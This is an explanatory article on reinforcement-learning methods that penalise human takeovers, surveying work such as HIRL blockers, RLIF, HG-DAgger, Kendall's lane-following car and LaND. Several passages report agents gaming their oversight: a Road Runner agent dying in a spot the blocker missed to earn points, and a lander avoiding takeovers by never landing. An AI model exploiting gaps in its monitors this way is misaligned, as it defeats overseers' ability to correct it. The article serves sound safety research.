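# Human takeovers as negative reward in reinforcement learning

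## What does it mean to treat a takeover as negative reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events. Engineers train robot arms, cars and game-playing programs this way. During training, a person often supervises the agent and takes control when something goes wrong. For example, a safety driver grabs the wheel, or an operator steers a gripper back towards the object it missed. Research papers usually call this an intervention. The plainer word "takeover" covers every case in which a supervisor overrides, replaces or stops the agent's action.

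Some training methods count the takeover itself as a bad outcome. When a human takes over, the agent receives a negative reward or its run ends early, and training then favours behaviour that makes takeovers rarer. With a self-driving car, for example, nobody has to write a formula that scores good driving, and the supervisor does not have to drive well, only to intervene at the right moments.

### The basic terms

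At each step the agent is in a *state* (for a car, its speed and camera image) and takes an *action*, such as setting a steering angle. It chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*. The action leads to a new state and earns a reward. Together, the state, action, reward and next state form a *transition*. An *episode* is a sequence of transitions that ends at a terminal or *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves and where all further reward is zero.

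What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with each further step into the future weighted down by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The reward is worth 0.86 now if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it, and 0.84 if it needs 17. A smaller γ makes the agent look less far ahead. As a rule of thumb, it looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps into the future, so with γ = 0.95 and ten steps a second, it looks about two seconds ahead.

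The *value* V(s) is the agent's expected return from state s if it follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is its expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows its policy. Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. An agent with good estimates of Q can choose the action with the highest Q in each state.

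Many of the methods below are *off-policy*, meaning they can learn from transitions produced by a different policy, such as an older version of the agent or a human operator. They store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. When a person is in the loop, this reuse saves a good deal of money because human attention is the main expense.

### What a takeover tells the learner

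A takeover provides several kinds of information. It shows that a person intervened and when. The person's actions at the controls are a sample of how a human acts in that situation. The takeover also changes what the agent experiences next. For example, a car that was drifting off the road returns to its lane, so the agent gathers its next experience there instead of in the ditch. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) find that current robot systems use all of this. One of them, HIL-SERL, stores the person's corrections in its replay buffers and learns from them alongside a reward for the task.

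Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, point out that most earlier research treated a correction as a new demonstration, or as a sign that the person preferred the corrected path to the original one, and ignored the decision to step in and its timing. When they added the moment of the takeover to a model that guesses where the person wants the gripper to go, the model made better early guesses from the first movement of the correction. The timing helped little with inferring the finer constraints of a task.

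The moments without a takeover are also evidence of how well the robot is doing. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the supervisor leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. The method therefore divides each episode into acceptable early steps, bad steps just before the takeover, and corrective actions worth copying. A reviewer of the earlier conference version doubted that real people are so prompt or consistent.

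The timing of a takeover can be worth relying on even when the correction is poor, because for many problems it is easier to notice a mistake than to fix it in the best way. A listener, for example, can hear a wrong note in a piece they cannot play. This difference is central to *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a method that learns from takeovers without a task reward. *RLIF* therefore models the supervisor with two separate policies. One moves the controls, perhaps badly. The other is a reference policy, which may be much better but serves only as the standard for judging the agent.

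The size of the asymmetry depends on the mistake. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people supervise agents that were learning Atari games. They chose "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a change of course at the last moment can still avert. In Pong, the forbidden event was the paddle entering a strip at the bottom of the screen. The overseer needed no skill at the game and only had to see the paddle coming and move it up. But to prevent the agent from losing a point, an overseer would have to understand the game, because the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

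*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. Eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks for about 200,000 transitions. The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to score human actions. The score is the number of steps to the goal after the person's action, divided by the number after the best action, so 1 is perfect and higher scores are worse. Corrective actions averaged 3.16, while ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91, so clumsiness at the controls doesn't fully explain the poor corrections. The robot ended up farther from the goal in 30.1% of the stretches under human control, and the person's action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

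The timing of the takeovers made more sense than the corrections. People reasonably took over when progress had stalled, meaning that the value of the robot's state had levelled off or dropped over the preceding steps. But the robot's action at the moment of takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times, so the takeover did not identify a particular bad action. A model based on stalled progress predicted takeovers better than the two alternatives that Teegavarapu and colleagues tried, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers, compared with 8.4% for random guessing.

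### Three ways to build in the penalty

In the simplest design, the episode continues after a takeover. The transition just before the takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other transition gets 0, as in RLIF. The person can hold the controls for a few steps and then hand them back, so one episode may contain several takeovers, each with its own penalty.

Another design ends the episode at the takeover. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a real two-seat electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control, so the value of a state corresponded to the distance the car would cover before that happened. No reward is negative in this scheme, but the agent loses the reward it would have earned by driving on. Suppose each step of driving earns 1 and γ is 0.9,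 the figure used on the car. Driving on forever is then worth 10, while three more steps followed by a takeover are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The driver could erase an episode that had ended for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as somebody else needing the road.

Ending the episode punishes the agent only if it would otherwise have collected more reward. If ordinary steps give no reward, a short episode and an endless one both have a return of 0, so the designer has to add an explicit penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) does this for emergency stops, which are takeovers that halt the agent without showing it a better action. The last transition gets a reward of −1 and the episode ends.

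In Saunders and colleagues' design, the overseer acts before the agent's choice takes effect. The agent proposes an action, and if the overseer judges it catastrophic, a safe action is sent to the environment instead and a penalty replaces the reward for that step. The agent thus learns that the proposed action lowers its reward, although the harm never occurred. Blocking the action prevents harm during training, which a penalty after the event cannot do, but the environment must be slow enough for a person to react. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the overseers, and later replaced the overseers with a learned blocker, a classifier trained on their decisions.

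### Copying the correction instead

The main alternative is imitation learning, which trains the agent to do what an expert did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the agent learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each state. Small errors compound, because a mistake puts the agent in a situation the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an agent that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits can incur up to T²ε in extra cost over T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is 100, so the agent could err at every step.

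Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the learner act, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains on everything so far. The extra cost then grows in proportion to T rather than T², provided the expert could recover from a single wrong action with little added cost. In the example above, it falls to about 1, plus a constant. This guarantee is relative to the expert's own performance, so it is useful only if the expert is good.

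DAgger is awkward for human experts. They either label actions that the machine never carries out, or share the controls with a learner that cuts in and out at random, which feels like steering lag and makes their labels less accurate. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human decide when to take over (HG stands for "human-gated"). The person takes over when the learner enters a dangerous situation, keeps undivided control until the car is safe again, and then hands control back. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data.

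HG-DAgger and the takeover penalty can use different parts of the same supervised driving session. HG-DAgger learns from what the person did after taking over, while the penalty applies to what the agent did before. When four people supervised several learning methods on two simulated tasks, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that HG-DAgger suffered from copying poor corrections too closely. RLIF, which uses the penalty, failed to learn the tasks at all within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. A penalty alone gives the agent less information per takeover than a decent correction, and the agent must discover the better action by itself.

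### A driver who brakes late

Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. HG-DAgger records the braking. The retrained policy will brake hard when an obstacle fills the windscreen, which beats hitting it, but the new data contain nothing about the fast approach that made the emergency, and the car will go on approaching too fast. (Classic DAgger would ask the expert about the approach as well, at the price of a label for every state along the way.)

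Suppose the last step before the takeover has a reward of −1, all other steps have a reward of 0, γ = 0.9, and no second takeover follows. The action one step before the takeover is worth −1. The action two steps before has a reward of 0 but leads to a state worth −1, so its value is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. The action three steps before is worth 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81. Training on the replay buffer spreads the penalty backwards one step at a time, even though the driver objected only at the end.

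One step before the takeover, it may be too late for any action to help, in which case every action scores −1 and the agent learns nothing about which to choose. Three steps before, easing off the accelerator may still lead to a stretch of road without a takeover, which is worth 0. Since 0 is better than the −0.81 for continuing toward the takeover, the updated policy slows down earlier, even though no one has shown it how. To make this comparison, the agent needs some experience of slowing down or of something similar. The penalty also shrinks with distance from the takeover. It is −0.39 ten steps before and about −0.05 thirty steps before (three seconds, if the car makes ten decisions a second), which errors in the estimates can easily obscure.

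Because the penalty depends only on whether a takeover follows, a car can also score 0 while behaving badly. A car that brakes violently by itself, just early enough that the driver doesn't press the pedal, scores 0, and so does a car that never leaves the kerb.

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, state the hope behind all these methods: a robot that learns to avoid disengagements, their word for takeovers, will perform the desired task. They trained a wheeled robot to travel along sidewalks, using 17.4 kilometres of driving with 1,926 disengagements, and it did better than both an imitation method and another reinforcement learning method. The conditions were favourable because the person disengaged the robot whenever it hit an obstacle or strayed into the street or a driveway, and the robot chose only its heading, so it could not avoid disengagements by standing still. Pronovost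 and colleagues describe a simulated lander without that restriction. Its supervisor took over only when it came down too fast near the ground, and training on takeovers alone taught it to avoid them by staying away from the ground instead of landing.

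## Can a penalty and a learned blocker prevent every catastrophe?

An agent learns from a takeover penalty only after it has done something that calls for a takeover, and a supervisor who reacts too late cannot undo the damage. Saunders and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, which they described as an action the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. They gave no formal definition beyond this and let the overseer decide which actions count.

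Ordinary trial and error cannot prevent every catastrophe. A *model-free* agent learns directly from experience, without a model to predict the results of its actions, so it avoids a harmful action only after trying it or something similar.

### From human overseer to learned blocker

Saunders and colleagues named their scheme HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning. A human overseer replaces each catastrophic action with a safe one and the reward with a penalty. Meanwhile, the program records every state, the action the agent proposed and whether the overseer blocked it. The researchers then use these records to train the blocker, a neural network that takes in the game image and the proposed action and learns to reproduce the overseer's decisions.

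The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks everything above a threshold. A miss allows a catastrophe, while a false alarm only makes the task harder to learn, so the researchers set the threshold to avoid misses, accepting some false alarms. The threshold can start very low, which blocks many harmless actions, and then rise until the agent can learn. Once the blocker does well on human decisions held back from its training data, the person can leave. The blocker stays in place permanently because the agent may still explore at random or forget what it has learned.

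The blocker also needs a safe replacement for each action it blocks, and the researchers took shortcuts here. In the game Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action with the "fire" command removed. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score so that the agent always had a move.

### Three Atari games

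Deaths in a video game do no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain events to count as catastrophes: entering the forbidden strip in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers watched each agent for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

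Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained with HIRL caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut deaths fiftyfold, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but the goal was to prevent them all.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. Saunders and colleagues attached it to agents with other network designs and another learning algorithm, and even to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. It stopped every attempt to enter the strip. But the rule it had to learn was very simple, because it depended only on where the paddle was and where it was going.

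### Penalised but not blocked

The most useful evidence of what a penalty can do alone comes from a comparison agent. A human blocked this agent's catastrophes at first, but afterward it could carry out catastrophic actions and was penalized for each one. It had to experience some catastrophes to learn from them, so the total could not be zero, but with a large enough penalty the rate should have dropped to zero quickly. In Pong and Road Runner, the researchers made the penalty larger than the best total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile.

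The penalised agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games. It also scored much worse than the blocked agent.

This had two plausible causes in Pong. The agent's policy was *stochastic*, meaning it drew each action at random from a probability distribution, so even a well-trained agent would sometimes draw a bad one. Or the agent may have undergone *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill as further training changes its weights. Once an agent has learned to avoid the strip, it stops receiving penalties, so its new experience no longer reinforces the avoidance.

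To tell these apart, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL agent attempted a catastrophe with the blocker still in place. They ran the agent with learning on and off, and with either a stochastic policy or a *deterministic* one, which always takes the most probable action. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

| Policy | Learning on | Learning off |
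|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

The attempts seem to have come mainly from continued learning rather than from random sampling of actions. While learning was on, they were more frequent with the deterministic policy than with the stochastic one. Switching learning off cut them by three quarters for the stochastic policy and ended them for the deterministic one. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability that the network assigned to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

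This is good evidence that forgetting caused the problem in Pong, but it is weaker evidence about the other games. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced all rewards to +1 or −1. The penalty for shooting a barrier was therefore no larger than the reward for a single success, and may have given the agent little incentive to stop. Saunders and colleagues did not run the same test on Road Runner.

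*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had already described agents on toy problems that kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they continued to learn. The proposed remedy is a separate "fear model", which estimates how likely a catastrophe is within a few steps and lowers the value of dangerous actions accordingly. It trains on a permanent store of dangerous states, which is practical because catastrophes are rare, but the agent still has to encounter those states before the model can learn from them.

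Forgetting still occurs in newer algorithms. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, found it in every deep learning setting they examined, including reinforcement learning. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a replay buffer helps as long as it holds the relevant data. They trained simulated cars on four kinds of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each. An algorithm that discards its experience after each update lost the ability to park in perpendicular spaces soon after the second task began. One with a buffer of a million transitions kept that ability until about step 1.25 million, by which time newer data was replacing the old.

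Rare catastrophes are a harder case than parking. If one transition in 100,000 is catastrophic, a buffer of a million contains about ten of them, and a random training batch of 32 will include one only about once in 3,000 updates. A simple remedy is to store dangerous transitions separately and keep sampling from them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Look Before You Leap*, both for their own method and for their version of HIRL. That version of HIRL had significantly fewer catastrophes than the same learning algorithm without oversight, even in tasks where its blocker could not save the agent. Xu and colleagues credit the divided buffer, though the agent also had a blocker and a penalty.

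Blocking without a penalty has the opposite weakness, because the agent never experiences the consequences of a bad action and so nothing trains it to stop proposing that action. When Xu and colleagues kept the blocker but set its penalty to zero, the agent's results varied widely and it never settled on the best policy. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, found that a robot protected by an automated safety rule learned to reach its goal but drove into the obstacle once they removed the rule.

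### Catastrophes that begin too early to block

All three Atari catastrophes were avoidable at the last moment, which suits a blocker that judges one action at a time. Xu and colleagues built two versions of a task, only one of which has this property. A puck has to reach a target without entering a forbidden area, and moves at up to 0.025 units per step. In the first version, it can change its speed by 0.025 per step, so it can stop at once. In the second, it can change its speed by only 0.002 per step and needs 13 steps to stop from full speed, so by the time the next step would take it into the forbidden area, no action can keep it out. HIRL prevented catastrophes in the first version, but did not do so reliably in the second or in three tasks with simulated robots.

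The paper's own method, MBHI, looks further ahead. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, and before each move it simulates several steps of the agent's current policy. The blocker checks every simulated step. If the highest danger score exceeds the threshold, a planner searches for a safer sequence of actions and carries out the first one. MBHI came close to zero catastrophes in both puck tasks and reduced them in the others. Choosing how many steps to simulate still requires some knowledge of the task.

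Delayed danger also seems to explain a mixed result in Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on a limited number of game levels and tested them on new ones. Averaging several independently trained networks reduced deaths in small grids where the lava was always one step away. It made no significant difference in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent that has jumped towards lava cannot save itself in mid-air. Disagreement between the networks helped predict a death one step ahead, which is too late for a human to rescue a jumping agent, but it was less useful ten steps ahead.

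More recent robot systems work backwards from the failure. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a classifier to recognise failures that are already visible, such as a toppled block. They combine it with a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after a given action. An algorithm then searches for states from which every available action ends in failure, and a *safety filter* overrides the robot before it enters one. In one simulated sequence, the filter detected the failure at step 14, when two blocks began to tip, while the classifier alone recognised it at step 28, when they had fallen over.

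The robot in that experiment had learned its task with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled at least one in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20%. Forgetting may explain the penalty's poor result, but the penalty was also mild enough that the agent could accept it in exchange for the reward for lifting a block. The filter also depended on examples of failure. For a test with a real robot arm and an open bag of sweets, the training data included 150 demonstrations in which the sweets spilled. Spilled sweets do little harm, but needing examples of failure defeats the aim of learning without a single catastrophe.

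### A death the blocker had not seen

Road Runner exposed a different weakness. Dying at the right time sends the player back to repeat part of the first level, where an agent can earn more points than on the harder second level. Reinforcement learning agents are known to exploit this by dying on purpose. The first Road Runner blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare for a long time.

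After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The position looked unlike those in the blocker's training data, and the blocker did not intervene. Saunders and colleagues went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to its final 0.0001 per frame.

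The speed of the repair is encouraging, but the failure follows from the design. HIRL penalizes the agent only when the blocker acts. A death that the blocker misses brings no penalty, and here it earned extra points, so training reinforced it. Random exploration over millions of frames was enough to find a gap in the blocker, even if the agent had no understanding of how the blocker worked. A blocker that performs well on ordinary test data can therefore fail once an agent has trained against it for long enough.

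A learned penalty can also pass on the classifier's quirks when it does apply. Xu and colleagues subtract the blocker's danger score from the reward at every step, so the penalty grows as the agent nears danger. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which describes a system for dexterous robot manipulation, instead trains a network to predict whether the operator will take over at the next step. It keeps this prediction out of the reward, on the grounds that including it would spread the operator's habits through all the value estimates, and uses it to discourage the policy from risky actions directly.

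One defence against unfamiliar failures is to treat unfamiliar situations as dangerous. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train several networks to predict what will happen next and count strong disagreement between them as a failure to avoid. They tested this in 1,000 runs of a simulated arm pulling the middle block from a stack. Without a filter, 41% of runs failed. A filter based only on labelled failures reduced this to 30%, and one that also avoided unfamiliar situations reduced it to 20%.

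This approach might well have caught an agent hiding in the corner of the screen, but nobody has shown that. The robot's policy in the block experiment was fixed, so it was not learning to exploit weaknesses in the filter, and Seo and colleagues say they cannot guarantee zero failures. Their filter also overrode the robot on 38% of steps, and 8% of runs ended in neither success nor failure, compared with 1% without the filter.

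Choosing the threshold is still as difficult as it was in 2017. Kenton and colleagues found that a blocker reduced deaths on new grids, but with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker also solved fewer new grids than the plain agent, possibly because the blocker stopped too many safe moves. When Nakamura and colleagues lowered a rival filter's permitted risk from 0.1 to 0.05, violations fell from 28% to 22% of runs, but unfinished runs rose from 4% to 70%. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the compressed description of the scene that such filters use. If the compression discards the detail that distinguishes a safe action from a dangerous one, the filter has to treat both the same way, so a setting that rarely accepts the dangerous action will rarely accept the safe one either.

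### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker with a short formula:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Their product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

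The estimate was this low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden strip. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the strip, and ρ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps from practice in a similar game, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days. The better an agent behaves, the longer a person has to wait for the mistakes needed to train its blocker. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching, because an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges.

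Labelling takes less time if the agent gets into dangerous situations sooner. In Space Invaders, the agent responded to having its first shots at a barrier blocked by staying at the left edge of the screen, away from the other barriers. Labelling enough shots at those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so Saunders and colleagues started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. Xu and colleagues also started some episodes with the agent near the obstacle, and they hid the game's own penalty for catastrophes so that the agent would keep making these mistakes. Labelling took them three to five hours per task. Outside a simulator, the overseer would have to catch each of the additional mistakes in time.

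In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to get more out of each human decision. Their agent first learned a model of its environment and used it to plan, while a person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps. The planner's successful runs then gave an ordinary model-free agent a head start, and the trained blocker checked that agent's moves. On a small island map surrounded by water, a blocker trained on 1,000 steps of the planner's behaviour matched the human's decisions 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on a model-free agent's behaviour.

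The new blocker mainly reduced false alarms. Prakash and colleagues report that it also caught more of the dangerous actions on average, but their own figures for four sizes of training set average 98% for the new blocker and 98.5% for the old. Even in tiny environments, the full system did not prevent every catastrophe, though it had far fewer than a model-free agent with a blocker: 7 against 54 on a four-by-four grid, and 22 against 157 on the island. Much of this reduction came from the planning and the head start, because even without any blocker the system had only 49 catastrophes on the grid and 100 on the island.

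*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) avoids the need for a person to watch over an untrained agent. People explored a three-dimensional game world safely for 160 hours, and the researchers used the recordings to train a simulator. People then spent another 10 hours rating sequences generated by the simulator, which taught the system what to avoid before the agent entered the real environment. During training, the agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often than a conventional one, and almost never if the human explorers' mistakes are excluded. The method took much more human effort than was needed in Pong, but the task was also far more complex.

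Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do when a single mistake could be irreparable. They prove that in general an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, there is a method for which both the rate of questions and the shortfall in safety compared with the mentor fall towards zero over time. The Atari blocker had no such guarantee, and its Road Runner version failed without asking a human for help.

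Current robot systems have greatly reduced human involvement, but mostly for reasons other than preventing catastrophes. Lin and colleagues developed UniIntervene, a learned system that takes over from a robot when the robot's progress stalls. They concluded from it that the main problem in supervised training is slow, unproductive exploration, and that catastrophic failure matters less. Its successor, UniIntervene++, learns during training when to take control from the robot's policy and when to give it back. Lin and colleagues report that on five real manipulation tasks, it had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL and a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. They still keep a person at the controls as a safety override.

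## What changes when a takeover ends the episode?

In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer corrected one action and the game continued. On a road, it is often simpler to end the episode when the driver takes the wheel, then start the car again from the middle of the lane. The agent then loses the rewards it would have received later, which works as a penalty only if those rewards would have been positive overall.

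### What the agent loses

Ending an episode changes one term in the learning rule. Many off-policy algorithms repeatedly move their estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target, which *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, gives as

y = r + γ(1 − c) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and "max" picks the best action there. The flag c is 1 if the transition ended the episode (in *ReBound*, through a collision) and 0 otherwise. When c = 1, only r remains, however valuable the next state might have been.

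Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent receives a reward of +0.1 at every step. If it could continue forever, its discounted return would be 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A takeover that ends the episode and gives no reward therefore reduces its return by 10. The loss is smaller if the episode would have ended later anyway. For example, it is 3.95 if another takeover was due 50 steps later.

Now suppose that each step gives a reward of −0.1, perhaps to penalize the use of time or energy. Continuing forever is worth −10 and a takeover is still worth 0, so the agent does best by provoking a takeover as soon as it can. A takeover penalty of 1 does not change this, because −1 is better than −10. The penalty has to exceed 10 for continuing forever to be better. If the agent can finish the task in 50 steps, finishing is worth −3.95, so a penalty of 4 is enough. But an untrained agent that has never reached the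 goal has no evidence that it can finish, and may well estimate the value of continuing at close to −10.

*ROSARL* (2023) analyses tasks of this kind, in which every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe final state. In a small example, the safe route becomes best once the penalty for the unsafe state exceeds 2. In general, the penalty needed depends on the task's *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps from any state to one that ends the episode.

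Adding a constant to the reward at every step, large enough to make all rewards positive, is an obvious fix, but it creates a new problem if success also ends the episode. With a reward of 0.1 per step and 1 for reaching the goal, an agent can collect 10 by never reaching the goal.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, encountered the sign problem while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. They used a method from *CaT* (2024) that treats breaking a limit as ending the episode with some probability, which rises with the size of the violation. The simulation continues, but the learner counts less of the future reward, so a probability of 0.3 means it counts 70%. This shrinks future penalties as well as future rewards, so breaking a limit reduces the robot's future penalties for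 power use or jerky movement. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replaced each penalty with a reward that is never negative, so that the robot gains points for using little power instead of losing them for using a lot. Their complete system broke no hard limits, and it spent up to ten times less time outside the soft ones than a version trained without constraints.

Ending the episode also limits what the agent can learn about recovery. *CaT* criticizes the simple rule of stopping at every violation because the agent never learns what happens afterward. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) defends the rule, arguing that an ideal policy never violates a constraint and so doesn't need to recover, and that stopping bad attempts early speeds up training. But actual policies make mistakes, so a robot that will later work without a supervisor needs some practice recovering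 from them.

Episodes also end for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour, such as a fixed time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the learner should then keep counting the value of the next state, which means leaving c at 0. Otherwise it learns that a good state is worth nothing because the time limit was reached there.

Keeping the next state's value in the training target when a takeover cuts an episode short can separate the takeover penalty from the loss of future reward. Pronovost and colleagues found that treating an emergency stop as a true ending reduced takeovers even when the penalty was zero. Their training objective contains other terms at every step, so ending an episode changes the total regardless of the penalty. They chose to cut the episode but keep the next state's value, leaving the explicit −1 as the penalty for a takeover.

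### Fifteen minutes on a private road

In 2018, Kendall and colleagues used the positive version of this arrangement, with forward speed as the reward, for the first demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. The network started from random weights. Its inputs were the image from one forward-facing camera and the car's speed and steering angle, and it output a steering angle and a target speed.

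The safety driver took control when the car had left its lane and could not recover, then drove it back to the centre of the lane, which took about 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the on-board computer ran 250 training updates, which took about 25 seconds. An episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, which capped a reward that grew with speed.

Kendall and colleagues compared two versions of the agent. One learned directly from the camera's pixels. The other first compressed each image into a short code, using a second network that trained alongside the policy. The table shows the best result for each method on the 250-metre road.

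| Policy | Training episodes | Training time | Metres per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from pixels | 35 | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 15 min | no takeover | 0 |

The successful agent covered only 195.5 metres during training, less than the length of the road it then drove without help. That is very little experience, but the agent trained on the same road, and the table leaves out less successful runs. The result shows that a speed reward and a driver's takeovers can teach lane following on one quiet road.

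With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step, a takeover 30 steps ahead lowers the value of continuing to drive by only 0.42 out of 10. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to avoid an imminent takeover but almost none to avoid a distant one.

Kendall and colleagues named other weaknesses. As the driving improves, takeovers become rarer and the training signal gets weaker. The reward also doesn't depend on where the car is supposed to go, so the agent may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns across oncoming traffic in Britain. The car had no opportunity to avoid such turns when it was only following a lane on a single road.

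### Predicting the takeover

LaND, Kahn and colleagues' method for a sidewalk robot, trains a network to predict takeovers directly, without value estimates. The network takes the current camera image and a series of planned headings, and estimates how likely a person is to have disengaged the robot by each future step. The training data came from six hours of driving, with one data point every half metre. Only about one point in 18 was a disengagement, so the researchers had half of the sequences in each training batch end in one.

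After a disengagement, a person steered the robot back onto the sidewalk, so what the robot would otherwise have done is unknown. Kahn and colleagues filled the remaining steps with random actions and labelled them all as disengaged, which made disengagement an absorbing state in the training data.

To choose a heading, the robot samples 8,192 possible action sequences, adds up the predicted probabilities of disengagement at each step, and looks for the sequence with the lowest total. It carries out the first action and then plans again. A disengagement counts at the step where it occurs and at every later step, so an early one adds more to the total than a late one. In an eight-step plan, a disengagement predicted with certainty adds 6 if it occurs at step 3 and 1 if it occurs at step 8. The planner therefore favors sequences that delay takeovers as long as possible, much like an agent that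 loses future reward when a takeover ends the episode.

LaND travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements on 2.3 kilometres of sidewalk that was not in the training data, compared with 13.4 metres for behavioural cloning and 2.0 metres for a reconstruction of Kendall and colleagues' method. A third of LaND's runs went further than 50 metres, while no run by the other two methods did.

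The figure of 2.0 metres is weak evidence of how well the original car drove. Kendall and colleagues had not published their code, so Kahn and colleagues reconstructed the method, replacing the speed reward with −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. They also trained it on recorded data, whereas the original car learned as it drove. The comparison does suggest that, given a fixed set of recordings, predicting takeovers a few steps ahead may be easier than estimating long-run values from occasional penalties.

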